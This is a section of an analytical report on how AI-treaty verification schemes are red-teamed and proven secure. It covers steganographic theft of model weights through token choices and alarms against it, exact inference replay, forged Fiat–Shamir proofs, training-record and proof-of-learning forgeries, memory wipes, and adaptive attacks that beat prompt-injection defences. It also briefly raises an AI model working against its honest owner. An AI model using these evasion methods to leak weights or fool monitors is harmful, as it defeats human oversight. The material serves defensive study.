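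A treaty between great powers has to account for OC5, the category RAND reserves for the few operations that a leading state cares about most. Secretly escaping a limit on AI could well be one of them. Cankaya uses the same category when explaining why rival states are unlikely ever to trust the same complex chip. The prover also has an advantage over RAND's attackers, because it starts inside its own building while they have to get into someone else's. The verifier cannot count on facing a smaller operation, although a covert adversary may prefer a small team that nobody will betray, since an operation with a thousand participants is hard to keep secret. A scheme that lets a company show its own regulator what it is doing faces a weaker prover and might reasonably aim for OC3.

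No published red team will have a billion dollars. Its sponsors can partly compensate by giving the attackers what a state would spend years acquiring: the full design, the source code, and many working devices to take apart. A team of ten that starts with all this may learn more than a team of a hundred that spends its first year obtaining it. The smaller team will still lack techniques that only an intelligence agency knows.

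### What a test report must state

"Independent attackers spent six weeks on version 1.2 of the tap and found nothing" could describe a serious test or a weak one. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center (TAIRC) about red-teaming AI systems, argues that testers should settle the terms before they start, beginning with the decision the test will inform. Otherwise, it says, a dramatic success is only an anecdote, and a clean result is more dangerous because people mistake it for proof of safety. A report that let readers judge the test of the imaginary tap might contain the following.

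| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Tap version 1.2 with its seal, on the cable to the outside network, without guards |
| Success | At least one gigabyte crosses the cable in a day with no matching hash and no alarm |
| Access | Full design and source code, twelve taps to dismantle, one working installation |
| Effort | Four people, 900 person-hours, six weeks |
| Budget | $400,000, including $90,000 for equipment |
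| Adaptation | The attackers saw every alarm and could revise and retry; they tried 31 designs |
| Out of bounds | Bribing staff, altering taps before delivery, attacking the hash function |
| Outcome | No success; two designs moved about a megabyte before an alarm |

The report of an attack should include person-hours, because calendar time doesn't show how much work went into it. Six weeks could mean four people working full time or one person working on Friday afternoons. The report should also include the budget, since some attacks depend more on an expensive instrument than on labour.

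The attackers should write down what counts as success before they begin. Otherwise, the developer can argue that a megabyte was trivial, a critic can call it a breach, and the results can't settle the dispute. The essay makes a similar point about words such as "unsafe", which it treats as conclusions rather than measurements.

Readers tend to skip the list of excluded attacks, although it affects how the result should be interpreted. The invented entry excludes bribery and tampering during delivery for sensible legal and practical reasons. A real prover would respect neither exclusion, and the null result provides no evidence about those attacks. When a developer withholds a component or a document, the essay recommends recording the gap as a limitation instead of assuming that the missing part works.

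Publishing all this need not give anyone instructions for an attack. The essay suggests keeping dangerous details in restricted annexes while the public version explains the method, the resources and the limits. The restricted part should be complete enough for another team to repeat the attack, including the configuration, the date and the failed attempts.

### Adaptive attacks

The entry on adaptation probably matters most. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For example, an adaptive attacker trying to evade a detector of secret training finds out which features the detector relies on and changes the training job until those features disappear.

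An attacker who knows the design gains much more if he can also see how the defence responds and try again. A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need all 10,000 tries, but if each dial clicks at its correct digit, 40 tries are enough. A detector that reports "72% likely to be training" helps an attacker in much the same way, because he can keep any change that lowers the figure. Even a yes-or-no answer helps if he can query the detector often enough.

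A prover with a private replica of the scheme can try attacks on it as often as it likes. A fair test therefore gives the red team a working copy, full knowledge of the design, the same feedback a prover could obtain, and enough time to use them. Tests without these advantages have misled designers before, and the test report should list which advantages the attackers had.

### How to read a null result

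Suppose each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 straight failures, it is about 1%. If the true success rate were higher than that, 300 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

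The formula works well when nobody chooses the trials adversarially. If 3,000 ordinary, honest jobs pass a check without a mismatch, the false alarm rate on similar jobs is probably below 0.1%. The formula also gives the figure of 3,000 random records in the earlier sampling example, where the prover cannot influence which records are sampled.

Attacks are different because the attacker chooses which one to use. The formula bounds the average success rate, but the verifier will face the best attack the prover could find. Suppose that there are 10,000 ways to disguise a forbidden job and exactly one of them always works, while the rest never do. Testers who try 300 at random have a 97% chance of finding nothing. They can then correctly report that a random disguise succeeds less than 1% of the time (the true figure is 0.01%). But a prover with a replica can try all 10,000 in about ten weeks,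 at ten minutes each, and then succeed every time with the one that works.

A red team's attempts are rarely independent. If 300 variations all rest on one mistaken idea about a seal, they will all fail, and the team has tested something closer to one idea than to 300. A large number of attempts can therefore make the testing look more thorough than it was. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* argues that a failed attack shows that the testers' own search did not find a failure, which does not rule out that another search would.

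A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. The essay cites a pilot study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which 51 red-teamers tried to make AI applications break their rules. The institute said it did not design this part of the study to mimic real use, and it ran a separate field test for that purpose. A verifier facing a hostile state cares mainly about what is possible, because the state will repeat any attack that works.

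So a null result is better read as a rough lower limit on the effort needed to find an attack than as an upper limit on a success rate. In the invented report, the team found no working attack in 900 hours, so a similar team with similar access would probably need more than 900 hours to find one, if one exists. How much more depends on how good the team was at finding flaws. The organisers could estimate the team's skill by secretly planting known flaws in the test devices and counting how many the team finds. This estimate would be imperfect, because the organisers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. How far a null result should change a distrustful state's beliefs also depends on what the state already suspected.

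### What size of evasion matters

Cankaya aims for a system in which any evasion is either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. He leaves open what "too small" means. He asks whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs, how large they would have to be, and how inference and reinforcement learning should count.

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans nuclear inspections around detecting the loss of a "significant quantity" of material. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent, so a red team that gets a megabyte of data past a network tap does not know whether the attack succeeded.

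The strength of an attack is hard to measure partly because the same hole can be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. If an attack lets one kilobit per second leave a data centre unrecorded, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But if each token, a word or piece of a word, takes 16 bits, the same hole carries about 160 million tokens a month, which is a great deal of output from a forbidden model. Cankaya thinks that a cap on covert bandwidth could make undisclosed AI work infeasible. The cap would have to be very low to prevent work that ends in a short answer.

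Small amounts of hidden computation also add up. A flaw that hides 0.1% of the work in a centre with 100,000 chips frees 100 chips, which is too few to train a leading model but enough to run a smaller one all year. If fifty such centres use the same tap, the flaw frees 5,000 chips. A red team should therefore report whether its attack succeeded, how much forbidden work it would allow and for how long, and whether it would work at other sites.

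Leakage to the verifier needs a much stricter limit. The verifier controls machines in the isolated recomputation room, and those machines handle model weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that even a leak of fewer than ten bits from that room could be consequential.

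## What does a security argument establish, and where can it fail?

A red team can try only some of the possible attacks on a scheme. A security argument is meant to cover the rest by reasoning, for readers who accept its assumptions. The weakest arguments list attacks and countermeasures. Statistical bounds and cryptographic proofs cover more attacks, and a computer can check some proofs line by line. All these arguments depend on assumptions about equipment and people, which a distrustful reader should examine first.

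### Lists of attacks and countermeasures

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how a company could detect the theft of a model's weights from the servers that run it. An appendix lists possible routes for theft: the text the model sends to users, developers' machines, backups, indirect signals such as the timing of replies, and training a copy on the model's answers. A second appendix suggests defences, including sending replies at a steady pace, encrypting backups and limiting how many questions each user may ask.

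Such a list shows that someone has considered these attacks and has a plausible answer to them. It doesn't cover attacks that nobody thought of, and the paper's list is explicitly non-exhaustive. It also doesn't show that the countermeasures work. For example, someone would still have to measure how much information the timing of replies leaks when they are sent at a steady pace.

### A statistical bound on hidden information

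The paper mainly deals with the first route on the list, in which the attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and controls every reply. The attacker can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text by choosing one plausible word over another, a technique called steganography. An accomplice posing as a customer can then decode them. The verifier is the company's security team, and the prover is a server that the team no longer trusts. A state has much the same problem when it wants to know whether a declared model produced the recorded outputs.

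The company can't expect to catch every hidden message. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem showing that, if basic cryptography works, for any practical detector some way of hiding messages will trigger it hardly more often than honest text does. They therefore try to limit how much an undetected attacker can send.

Their method is a form of recomputation. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a score at each step. The software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the company records with the reply. Later, an isolated server takes a random sample of the recorded replies. It runs a trusted copy of the model on each one, adds the same random numbers and works out which token should have come next at each position. Because the server continues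 from the recorded text, a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the check at later positions.

Honest replays still differ slightly from the original because chips round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests they are handling at once. The effect on the scores is tiny and changes the chosen token only when two tokens are nearly tied.

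The verifier therefore estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce the received token through rounding alone, and accepts the token if that likelihood is above a threshold. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them carries at most log₂ k bits, which is zero when only one token is acceptable. In the experiments, the verifier would accept more than one token at about 2% of positions. If each of those allows two tokens, the attacker can send at most 0.02 bits per token on average, compared with about 16 bits for a freely chosen token.

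The paper's most general theorem follows from the same counting. If the verifier would accept only M different replies, the attacker can convey at most M different messages. An n-bit secret has 2ⁿ possible values, so the chance of conveying it in one reply is at most M/2ⁿ, whatever encoding the attacker uses. The theorem also gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, but that bound exceeds 100% at any threshold strict enough to be useful, so the rate is known only from measurement.

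Rinberg and colleagues took the measurements on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chats and up to 500 tokens per reply. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200. They report a false-alarm rate below 1% in the abstract and of 0.01% in the list of contributions. If false alarms were independent, a 500-token reply would have a 99% chance of containing at least one falsely flagged token at a rate of 1%, and a 5% chance at 0.01%.

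Readers can check a published argument, and one theorem in this one appears to contain a mistake. Two further theorems cover an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. With the 2% figure and two possible tokens, one theorem gives a limit of about 0.02 bits per token. The other requires stricter control of the random numbers and should give a tighter limit, but its printed formula comes to about 0.86 bits. The formula seems to treat a token that the attacker cannot choose as always wrong, when it would be right half the time by chance. Correcting for that gives about 0.0003 bits. The main result doesn't depend on this theorem.

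It does depend on these assumptions:

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The verification server is honest | It can approve anything |
| The log holds every reply that leaves the building, unaltered | The attacker uses replies that nobody will check |
| Nobody can predict which replies the server will sample | The attacker uses the others |
| The attacker cannot choose the random seeds | The choice of seed carries a message, and the replay matches perfectly |
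| The attacker has no side channel, such as timing, and no physical access | The data leaves without passing through the text |
| The model does not give away its own weights as normal behaviour | The replay reproduces the leak and approves it |

The paper's threat model allows outside attackers to choose the seeds. This contradicts an appendix, which forbids it and says the guarantees would otherwise "degrade sharply".

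The 2% figure also comes from ordinary chats, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find prompts that produce more near-ties. The equipment matters too. When they sent one prompt to an OpenAI model 1,000 times with the same seed, about 5% of the points in the replies had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machines.

Slowing a theft down helps only when the secret is large. A thief who already has an encrypted backup needs to steal only the 256-bit key. At 0.5% of 16 bits per token, that key could fit into about 3,200 tokens, or seven replies of the length tested.

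Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr exposed another assumption in an October 2026 follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, which attacked the earlier method in simulation. Warr worked on both papers, so this counts as developer red-teaming. The original method sorts doubtful tokens into "suspicious" and "dangerous" but doesn't specify how many should trigger an alarm. On all four models tested, an alarm set to go off at the first dangerous token missed an attacker who didn't know the seed. It also went off in 98% to 100% of honest runs of 250 replies.

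On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the missed attack carried 0.12 bits per token, or about 0.7% of capacity, which exceeds the original bound of 0.5%. The bound seems to use the rate of suspicious tokens in honest traffic, so it limits an attacker only if someone responds when that rate rises.

The replacement that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose works like a gambler betting that the server is cheating. The gambler's stake starts at 1, grows after a reply with an unusually large mismatch, and shrinks after any other reply. The researchers set the odds so that the stake cannot grow on average if the server is honest. The alarm goes off if the stake reaches 200, and by a theorem from 1939, an honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever triggering it. Adding another 1 in 200 for unlucky calibration, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

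This alarm caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every run, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and never went off on honest traffic. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked more slowly could still escape it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the alarm caught none of the runs at 0.03 bits per token. The guarantee also assumes that honest traffic keeps resembling the traffic used for calibration. A hostile prover would have reason to make the calibration traffic as noisy as possible, because noise makes leaks harder to detect.

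### Removing the numerical slack

If replays matched exactly, the attacker would have no rounding differences to hide behind. Researchers disagree about whether verifiers can expect that.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed the same replay test at the same time, and several people worked on both papers. *DiFR* considers a milder form of cheating, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly runs a cheaper version. More than 98% of tokens matched on replay. Within 300 tokens, the test scored above 0.999 at distinguishing the full model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It still worked when the cheater adjusted the randomness of the model's choices, a tactic that reduced a simpler statistical test almost to guessing. But that tactic was adapted to the simpler test, so the result is weaker evidence about an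 attack designed to beat DiFR.

The test was weaker when the verifier had to accept several kinds of honest equipment. When the test allowed two generations of NVIDIA chips, its basic version could not detect a small change to the randomness setting on Qwen3-30B-A3B. One honest software package differed from the reference about as much as a deliberately degraded model, and Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Under a treaty, a prover could exploit this weakness by declaring as many kinds of equipment as the verifier would tolerate.

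Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the variation is deterministic. The order of addition depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch, and with these held constant his repeated runs agreed to the last bit. The exceptions came from atomic operations, in which different parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The verifier can therefore demand an exact match if the prover avoids those operations and records the chip model, the exact weights, how the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step.

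The verifier doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors. For an attention block, one of the repeated parts of a language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. From his figures, checking 3,200 requests of typical length a day would take at least about 30 server processors, which is very few for a large data centre.

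Others remove the slack by changing how the model runs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that fixes the driver versions and bans atomic operations, so that verification only requires comparing two strings of bytes. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers, for which the order of addition makes no difference, and reports identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips. It compares the method's speed with that of its own slower version, so it doesn't show how fast the method is compared with normal inference.

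Karvonen and colleagues expected statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use a mix of different chips and software. The disagreement may be more about what a verifier can require than about arithmetic. A treaty could require a cloud company to record every batch size, while a customer would struggle to make it do so.

Exact replay does not stop an attacker from choosing the seeds, and it detects only changes that affect the numbers. Some engineers now write software that gives the same answer at every batch size, for legitimate reasons. Cankaya points out that a verifier can't infer the batch size from the outputs of such software, so they would no longer help the verifier notice undeclared requests in a batch.

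His experiments covered inference on NVIDIA chips but not training, which can involve atomic operations at several stages. The imitation software doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most leading models. The experiments are good evidence that an honest prover can pass an exact check, which would help reduce false alarms, but they didn't include a prover trying to cheat.

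### A cryptographic proof and its ideal hash function

Many cryptographic proofs work by reduction, showing that anyone who could break the scheme could use the same method to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard, such as factoring a very large number. Such a proof covers even attacks nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within the threat model. The reader must still accept that the problem is hard, that the threat model describes the attacker's real powers and that the software implements the design correctly.

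Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computation depend on arguments of this type, but they have been very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 800 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days.

In the basic form of many such systems, the prover commits to something about its computation before the verifier sends a random challenge, so the prover cannot prepare for the challenge. This exchange is inconvenient if many people want to check the same proof, or if the verifier is not there at the time. In the Fiat–Shamir method, published in 1986, the prover instead generates each challenge by applying a hash function to its own messages, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

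Security proofs for this method usually replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary box that gives a fresh random answer to every new question. A real hash function, however, is a short public program that the prover can study. Cryptographers already knew of protocols that were secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but those protocols had been designed to fail, as Fenzi (2026) explains in *How to prove more false statements*.

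*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) demonstrates the same failure in a type of proof system used in practice. Given any program and any output, the attack constructs a second program that behaves identically to the first, along with a proof that the verifier accepts, claiming that the second program produces that output even if it doesn't. The attack disproves the assumption that a real hash function can stand in for a random oracle regardless of which program the proof is about. The earlier theorems were correct, and the attack didn't break a hash function in the usual sense.

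For a verification scheme, this means two states could agree on exactly what an approved program does and still be vulnerable if the prover writes the code. They would need to agree on the code itself, and the verifier should be wary of any code the prover supplies.

The result's practical importance is disputed. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable situations "highly contrived" but accepts that the result rules out a general proof that the method is secure. Fenzi has since extended the limits to more proof systems.

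Supporters of proofs argue, with good reason, that a proof narrows the search for attacks. If the reasoning is sound, any attack within the threat model has to go through one of the assumptions, so attackers and defenders can both concentrate on a short list. Cryptographers had long worried about the random oracle assumption, for example. Schneier mentions dozens of papers on weaknesses in Fiat–Shamir since 1986, and the cryptographer Matthew Green, in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, describes the random oracle as one of his favourite bugaboos. A proof helps less with assumptions that nobody wrote down, such as the one about reacting to suspicious tokens.

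### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it would catch a mistake like the one in the weight-theft paper. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. The checker is small, and people can verify it separately.

A reader still has to trust a few things. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, on a proof that AI agents wrote in 2026, states that the proof uses only the Lean proof assistant's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem rather than a similar one.

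With software, the intended statement is harder to define. For a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, it is fairly clear that the instructions should do what the source code says. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists the CompCert compiler, from 2005, among the field's first major successes. The claim "this tap is secure" doesn't translate as obviously into properties to prove, so somebody has to choose them.

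Such proofs are not widely used because they take so much work to write. Kleppmann predicts that AI will reduce that work enough for people to verify much more software, and Anthropic reports that its agents finished the Fermat proof in a little under two weeks. Making proofs easier to write could be very useful for verification schemes, because their taps and checking machines need trustworthy software.

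However, each proof covers only the property chosen for it. For example, a proof might show that a tap's software can never crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. That proof doesn't cover larger inputs, and software without memory errors can still give a wrong answer.

Such proofs also don't cover tampering with hardware, such as the sabotage of a chip's impurities mentioned earlier. They apply to a mathematical description of the program, which assumes that the chip carries out every instruction correctly and that the memory returns whatever the program stored there. Someone who alters the chip, disturbs its power supply or changes the contents of its memory from outside makes those assumptions false, so the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the real machine. Physical attacks on TEEs exploit the same difference between the description and the hardware.

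## What do designers learn by attacking their own scheme, and what do they miss?

Someone has to attack the real equipment to find out whether it behaves as the security argument assumes, and the designers are usually the first who can. They know how each part works and which parts they were unsure about. They can start cheaply on a half-finished prototype and change the design as soon as an attack works. Outsiders usually arrive later and spend part of their time learning what the designers already know. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke a dozen published defences but still advise designers to attack their own work, because designers are often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

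Designers can also estimate how much extra computation cheating requires. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, mounted outside the chips, for detecting training hidden among declared inference. The strongest attack its designers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. A prover with 1,000 chips to spare would therefore get the work of about 520. The 93% figure is provisional, because another attacker might find a disguise that needs less computation.

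### Checking a record of training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested their own scheme and published a list of attacks it would miss. The scheme is meant to let a verifier confirm which data a developer used to train a model, so that the developer can't hide, for example, a collection of texts on hacking. The developer hands over a transcript, which contains the data in order of use, the training code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined, so the scheme is designed to catch a false transcript with less computation.

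One check relies on a model predicting a text unusually well just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this by subtracting the model's error on the text from its average error on texts it has never seen. In an honest transcript, the difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the text's declared place in the training order.

The scheme also derives the model's starting point and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single bit produces an unrelated order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits a finished model. This part of the argument assumes the hash function is a random oracle, though Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no real function is one. Finally, the verifier can retrain any suspicious segment and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

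For the main tests, they trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint after each of 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of cheating. The first two in this table came from earlier research, and they added the other two.

| Cheating | What gives it away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two training runs and hiding the data used early in the second | The weights jump abruptly, and the model shows no memory of earlier data | Caught |
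| Inventing checkpoints to smooth out that jump | The usual memory of recent data is missing | Caught by checking 1% of the data |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | The weights move unusually far in the affected segment | Caught in the simulations, but a modest amount in a few segments would escape |
| Skipping some of the declared data | The model remembers less of the segment than it should | Flagged even when only 5% was missing, with retraining needed to confirm |

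The new checks take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, but retraining takes far more. If undeclared data went into one of 18 segments and left no visible jump, a verifier that retrained two segments at random would have an 11% chance of picking the right one, and would use about 11% of the compute of the whole run. If the data was spread over nine segments, retraining two would have a 76% chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling works much better on millions of small records than on a few large ones.

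Choi and colleagues did not claim to have tried every attack. They warned that a prover might combine several attacks, declare false training settings, or make small changes that install a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The protection based on data order doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training starts.

Three years later, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested this scheme and two others with an adaptive attack that changes selected answers while leaving a model's overall test scores almost the same. The attack got past each scheme in at least one setting. Choi and colleagues had already named small changes as a weakness, so they seem to have known roughly where their scheme would fail but hadn't measured how badly. Su and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing these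 schemes with a new one of their own, which they reported had withstood every attack, including the adaptive one. Their test of their own scheme is developer red-teaming, while their attack on Choi and colleagues' scheme came from outside.

### Wiping a computer's memory

With hardware, designers often have to find out whether a mechanism works before they can attack it. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the firm's first test, in 2026, of a way to make a prover erase everything stored in an AI server, so that no undeclared model or unfinished training run survives. The verifier sends a short seed, from which the prover must calculate enough random-looking numbers to fill the memory. The verifier then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a deadline too short to recalculate them. A prover that keeps answering correctly must have stored nearly all the numbers, which leaves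 almost no room for anything else.

The engineers started with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. They then timed the method on hardware that included NVIDIA H200 chips and scaled the results up to one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system. Wiping the tray's working memory would take about 43 minutes, and wiping its disks as well would bring the total to about 24 hours.

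The security of the wipe depends on how fast the prover can compute hashes. Replacing a missing number would take at least 65,536 hashes, and the assumed deadline is one millisecond. The test processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond, so a processor 1.6 times as fast could beat the deadline. Amodo Design considers a millisecond a safe overestimate of the time an honest reply needs. If the deadline were a tenth as long, a cheating prover would need a processor 16 times as fast as the one tested.

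These experiments measured speed and coverage, and Amodo Design reports no attempt to smuggle data through a wipe. Under this report's grading rules, the experiments therefore add useful measurements to a security argument but don't count as red-teaming. The firm also had to correct its first wipe times, which were wrong because they left out part of a security requirement.

Cankaya calls the work early-stage and wants red teams to find out what a prover could do with storage that nobody can erase. Amodo Design expects less than one gibibyte to remain unwiped, mostly because the operating system and drivers need it. At one byte per parameter, a gibibyte could hold a model with about a billion parameters.

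### Why a clean result can mislead

Defences for language models provide the most striking evidence about designers' clean results. These defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page take over a model working for someone else. Designers often test them on a fixed collection of old attacks.

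Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences with methods tuned to each one and plenty of computing power. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
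|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel, which checks whether the model can still repeat a secret word | Near zero | Every case tested |

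The other eight did little better. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for attacks, held up best, but 71% of the attacks still got past it. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers and compared their results with an automated search in some scenarios. In those scenarios, the contestants together beat every defence, while the search succeeded 69% of the time.

This is strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks, but weaker evidence that designers can't test their own work, because the re-test changed both the attackers and the attacks. Nasr and colleagues credit Prompt Sandwiching to Schulhoff, one of their own group. Their attack on another defence, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how MELON works and 95% with full knowledge, which suggests that a determined search matters a good deal by itself. Designers with the same methods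 and budget might well have found most of these failures themselves.

Designers can miss a flaw because they stop testing too early. They usually repair a scheme after a successful attack and then test it again, so the version they publish has often just passed its latest test. Suppose a flaw remains and each week of attacks has a 10% chance of finding it. A team that tests for two weeks has an 81% chance of missing the flaw, compared with 35% for a team that tests for ten, but if both miss it, both can truthfully report that no attack on the published version succeeded.

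More time helps designers less if they overlook an attack, because they will neither try it nor defend against it. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, studied schemes that use training records to show who trained a model. They found that designers had chosen their tests by intuition and observation, and that simple attacks soon broke schemes that had seemed secure. They broke one type themselves by slightly modifying a known attack.

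But designers sometimes discover later what they missed. One designer of the method for detecting the theft of model weights later showed, with new colleagues, that the method did not specify its rule for raising an alarm.

Selective reporting is harder to study because researchers can't count unpublished attacks. A re-test can't show whether designers never tried a strong attack or tried one and didn't report it. Choi and colleagues' list of missed attacks and Amodo Design's correction show that some designers publish unwelcome results, but not how common this is.

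Readers can more easily check what the designers counted as an attack. Su and colleagues' figure of 0% covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, the calculated adjustments that guide each step of training. They openly exclude other deviations and attacks on the optimizer's state, the information the training software carries from one step to the next. The figure is misleading only if someone quotes it without these limits.

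### How far this carries over to hardware

The percentages for language models are weak evidence of how often attacks on a network tap or a sealed cabinet would work. An attacker can try thousands of messages on a chatbot with almost no penalty for failure. An attempt on a sealed device may destroy it, and a covert prover that fails on the installed device may be caught. Many checks in a verification scheme also leave less room for persuasion, since two hashes either match or don't. Nasr and colleagues themselves distinguish defences that can be broken in a day on a cluster of chips from cryptography that would take more computation to break than anyone has.

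The findings apply most directly to software that makes judgements. Cankaya considers using AI inspectors to decide whether recorded work broke a rule, and lists their resistance to prompt injection as an open problem. A detector that classifies power readings has a similar weakness against a prover with a replica.

Even a purely physical test can be evaluated against only the equivalent of a fixed attack. Amodo Design calculated its security margin for the processors it had tested, but a real prover would look for the fastest device it could connect without the verifier noticing.

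Combining several imperfect layers may not produce a strong scheme. In the re-test, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, and concluded that adding more would not solve the problem. Filters that work in similar ways are likely to fail on similar attacks. A network tap and a power meter have less in common, so the case for combining them is stronger.

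### Criticism before anything is built

Designers can reduce their blind spots by showing their plans to outsiders early. Cankaya invited criticism of his draft, included questions for specialists throughout, and thanked three readers by name for comments on the previous version.

The invitation brought in some useful objections, which are much easier to address during design than after thousands of devices are in place. One reader doubted that a verifier could demand exact replays of AI work, because a single unpredictable component would prevent a match. Cankaya replied with his own experiments, and the reader conceded the point for inference but not for training. The same reader argued that a cheater could hide among ordinary errors until repeated false alarms led the verifier to ignore them. Another reader pointed out that the threat model covers dishonest governments and companies but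 not an AI model that works against an honest owner.

The value of an open invitation to find flaws depends on who responds. Volunteers may skip the dull parts of a long document, and a government that finds a useful flaw has a reason to keep it secret. Some faults also appear only in a working device. Amodo Design's engineers bought a drive advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second, and discovered only when they tried to fill it that it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes and averaged roughly 160 megabytes a second.

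## What have independent attackers found that designers had not?

In the three cases below, attackers with no stake in a scheme's assumptions exploited one that its designers had not tested hard enough or had declared out of scope. The schemes are records of AI training, protected areas of chips, and the seals that inspectors put on cabinets and containers, and a treaty on AI data centres might well use all three.

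### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a record that would show that someone had trained a model. One intended use was settling ownership disputes. A thief who copies a finished model has its weights, but only the owner should be able to produce its training history. As in the later scheme of Choi and colleagues, the trainer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data, and a verifier can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and measure the distance between its result and the recorded one. Because of rounding and other noise, the two rarely match exactly, so the verifier accepts any distance below a set tolerance.

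Jia and colleagues claimed that forging such a record takes at least as much computation as training the model. They analysed a forger who runs the training backwards from the finished weights, and found that this takes no less computation than running it forwards. They also considered other forgeries, such as joining pieces of unrelated records, which leaves an abrupt jump. A verifier could therefore save work by repeating only the largest steps in each pass through the data. They did not prove their claim for every kind of forgery.

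Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records that passed the check. They worked at Zhejiang University and had no part in the design. They gave themselves only the access that the original threat model allowed, which included the finished model and permission to alter the training data. Their attack depended on that permission. A forged record had to be long enough to pass and short enough to be cheaper than honest training, which took 78,000 steps in the two larger experiments. These are the results of the faster of their two working attacks, on small image-recognition models:

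| Training images | Shortest forgery that passed | Length at which forging took as long as training | Lowest cost, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
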